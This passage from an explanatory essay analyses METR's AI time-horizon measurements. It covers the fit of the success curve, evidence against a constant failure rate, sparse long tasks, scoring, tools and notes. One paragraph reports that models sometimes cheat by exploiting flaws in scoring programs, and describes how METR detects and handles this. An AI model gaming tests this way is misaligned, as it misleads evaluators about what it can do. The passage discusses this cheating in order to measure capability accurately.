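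METR's figures imply a much shorter 80% horizon for this model, a little over an hour. That corresponds to β of about 0.6.

| Time a person needs | Success, constant failure rate | Success, METR's curve with β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 82% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 30% |

On METR's curve, the model fails more often at short tasks, and less often at very long ones, than a constant failure rate per minute would predict. Taken literally, this would mean the rate falls as tasks get longer.

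Part of the mismatch comes from the way METR fits the curve. Models occasionally fail even trivial tasks. With h = 12 hours and β = 1, the curve predicts only about one failure in 4,300 attempts at a ten-second task, so a single failure on such a task makes the fit much worse. With β = 0.6, it predicts about one in 150. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

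To see how much this matters, METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over 2 hours. With a constant failure rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 9 hours would have an 80% horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, so the refit removed most of the mismatch.

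METR also tried about ten other curves and fitting methods. For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. One of these curves, the Weibull, includes a constant failure rate as a special case but also lets the rate rise or fall with task length. It predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about as well as the standard curve. The two horizons for Opus 4.6 are therefore too uncertain to rule out a constant failure rate. METR (2026) also warns that the 50% and 80% horizons aren't independent measurements. Because both come from one curve fitted to all the tasks, a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

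Repeated attempts at the same task are a better test. If fatal mistakes struck at random, a model would sometimes succeed at a task near its horizon and sometimes fail. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed at another third. With six attempts per task, a constant failure rate would give the same result every time on at most about 7% of these tasks. So GPT-5's success depended mostly on the task, not on luck.

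Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models and 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if each attempt had been an independent draw from the fitted curve. They also estimated from the data how difficulty changes with task length, and found almost no rise between 2 and 30 minutes. Under a constant failure rate, a model with a 10-minute horizon would complete 87% of 2-minute tasks and 13% of 30-minute tasks, but the two were about equally hard for models.

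Together these results are strong evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks. They fit better with a rate that is low on tasks where the model has the right skills and very high where it doesn't. Averaging over such tasks produces a success curve that falls quickly at first and slowly later, just as averaging over unknown hazards turns exponential discounting into hyperbolic discounting. With β = 1, METR's formula becomes 1/(1 + t/h), which is the hyperbola with k = 1/h.

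### Too few long tasks

Estimates of the strongest models' time horizons depend on very little data. Of the 228 tasks in the January version of METR's task set, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. None takes more than 30 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon and calls the benchmark nearly saturated.

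A few tasks can change the result considerably. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on these tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%, but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon. For example, an error that made all tasks look twice as long as they are would double every horizon but leave the growth rate unchanged.

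Scoring is another source of error, because a model can pass some tests by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches the runs for cheating with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review suspicious runs before it settles the scores. When the curve is flat, the decision whether to count cheating as success can greatly change the horizon. Suppose a model honestly completes half of all 12-hour tasks and cheats on another 30%. If METR counted the cheating as success, 12 hours would become the model's 80% horizon instead of its 50% horizon. With β = 0.6, the 50% horizon is ten times the 80% horizon, so it would rise to 120 hours, provided that cheating shifted the whole curve in the same way.

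These tasks are too easy to measure the limits of later models. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Its remaining weaknesses had little to do with task length. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR (2026) also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on information from Anthropic and a task about training a small language model quickly.

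In November METR published results on a wider set of tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A model can thus complete very long tasks with a clear right answer and still do badly at shorter ones that call for judgement.

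### Why neither measure is a discount horizon

Neither look-ahead studies nor time-horizon tests give the model a choice between an early reward and a late one, so they don't show how much it discounts later rewards. A model that didn't discount at all could still have a 50% time horizon of four minutes because it writes poor code.

A model's horizon also varies with its skill at a type of task, even if its patience stays the same. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the model operates a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, partly because the models saw poorly.

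A strong discount could still lower a model's score, because an agent that cares little about a distant reward might stop early or skip a tedious check, and METR would record a failure. But confusion, forgetting and a tight limit on the amount of text can cause the same failure.

The risk of failure can also act like a discount when an agent chooses between tasks. Suppose an agent with no time preference and a constant failure rate can attempt either a one-hour task worth 1 or a 12-hour task worth 1.8. If its 50% horizon is 12 hours, the short task has an expected value of 0.94 and the long one 0.90, so it should choose the short one. An observer might mistake this for impatience, but unlike a time preference, the effect weakens as the agent becomes more reliable. If its horizon doubled to 24 hours, the expected values would be 0.97 and 1.27, and it should choose the long task.

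### How tools and notes enter the score

METR always tests a model together with software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. It first tries out different versions of this software on a small set of practice tasks.

When METR moved its tests from one software platform to another, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the older tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while that of o3 fell from 94 to 78. These changes were well within the margins of error, though GPT-4o and o3 succeeded significantly more often on the old platform. Both platforms gave the models tools, so the comparison doesn't show how far the horizons would fall without them.

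A tool can lengthen the horizon by preventing fatal mistakes. In the constant-rate model, a test program that catches half of them would halve λ and double every horizon, from 12 to 24 hours at 50% success and from 3.9 to 7.7 hours at 80% success.

The people whose completion times set the task lengths generally have the same resources as the agent. If a new search tool halves the time people need for an eight-hour task, the task counts as four hours long. If the tool helped people but not the model, the model's measured horizon would fall even though it solved as many tasks as before. To measure how much a tool helps the agent, we would have to keep the human times fixed and run the agent with and without the tool.

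Extra tools can also make plans less accurate. When Sun and colleagues added irrelevant but similar-looking tools to their planning tasks, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 77% to 55% on complete plans and from 85% to 79% when it planned only the next few actions. A model writing a complete plan has more chances to pick a wrong tool and sees no results that might reveal the mistake.

Notes matter most in tasks where later steps depend on earlier ones. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. An agent that forgets them may try the same repair again. In the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, the Gemini 2.5 models and most of the open models planned best early in a run and got worse as the history grew, whereas GPT-5 did best midway through. If an agent plans worse as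 its history grows, a short file of failed repairs could help it finish longer tasks because it would not have to work from the full history, even if it looks no further ahead.
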